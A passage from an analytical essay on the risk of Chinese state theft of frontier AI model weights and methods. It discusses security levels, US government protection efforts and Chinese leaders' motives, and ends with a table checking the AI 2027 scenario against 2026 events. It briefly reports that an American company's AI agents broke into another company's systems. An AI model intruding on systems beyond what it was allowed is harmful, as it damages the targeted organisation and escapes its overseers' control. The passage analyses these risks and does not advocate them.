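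Protection against the most capable states looks much further off. RAND's experts thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the top two levels for methods would require closed facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need these measures to start now on the ones that take longest, even if full protection is years away. Coxon complains that AI companies vet their staff far less than defence contractors do.

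The US government has begun to offer AI companies help with security. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The agencies are to work with companies on security research, share intelligence about threats and combat distillation (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). But the government has also been in a dispute with one of the companies it would need to protect. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

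A Chinese planner who followed these events would probably expect the easiest fast routes to close within a year or two and the quiet ones to stay open much longer. That gives some support to the assumption that better security will soon end the opportunity, but only for noisy theft. A state with good insiders could conclude that it has plenty of time.

### How Chinese leaders see the stakes

Noisy theft makes most sense to leaders who think that AI will decide which country dominates. American leaders have stated that belief most plainly. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and President Trump has often said that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese leaders may agree in private, but their country's behaviour is hard to interpret.

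Most of China's leading companies give away their best models. Before this happened, Dean argued that a trailing country has little to lose by publishing, because its rival already has better methods, and a lot to gain from its companies learning from one another. He expected China to turn secretive only once it had nearly caught up. Openness is therefore little evidence of whether China's leaders think AI is a decisive strategic asset.

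The organisation of China's industry is a better test of whether its leaders expect a winner-takes-all race. If they did and were short of chips, they would have a strong reason to put those chips into one project. The newspaper Nikkei counted 16 new models from ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026 alone, NDTV reported. That suggests a competitive industry, though the government could be running a national project in secret alongside it.

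Chinese companies' distillation campaigns and efforts to obtain American chips show that they badly want American capabilities. But they would want those capabilities to compete commercially, whatever their leaders believed about superintelligence, so their behavior is weak evidence of whether the state would risk a crisis to steal weights.

Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly. They are hearing American officials describe superintelligence as a matter of national survival, and in July they saw an American company's AI agents break into another company's systems. If a new model could clearly do its own research, the leaders might adopt the American view within weeks, and an operation that had been too risky in 2026 could then seem worth the risk.

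### *AI 2027*'s picture of 2026

*AI 2027* sets the theft just after the end of 2026, so its account of that year can be checked against events. The table covers the features most relevant to the theft.

| Feature | *AI 2027* and Dean's supplement, for 2026 | What the evidence from 2026 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | About six months | About seven months on average since 2023 |
| China's share of AI computing power | 12% | At most 6% to 9% |
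| Chinese industry | Companies begin pooling their research in mid-2026 | Ten companies released 16 models in September |
| Research speed-up at the leading company | Algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast early in the year, about twice as fast by December | No visible bend in Epoch's index, which could hide a speed-up of this size |
| Security of weights | SL3 by the middle of the year | OpenAI tightened controls after July, to an unknown level |
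| Security of methods | Little change, with insights easy to steal | Small teams broke into two leading companies |
| Spies | About 1% of people with access to secrets | One conviction linked to China, one Saudi case awaiting trial, and unproven claims |

*AI 2027* did well on the lead and on the weak protection of methods, both reasonable extrapolations from early 2025. Its clearest miss is its prediction that China would pool its AI research. In the scenario, the pooled project gives China's leaders a site, cut off from American cyberattacks, where they can run the stolen Agent-2 at scale. A government that stole a model in early 2027 with its chips still spread among ten rival companies would first have to choose a company to give it to, or take chips from the others. Either would use up some of the months that the theft had gained.
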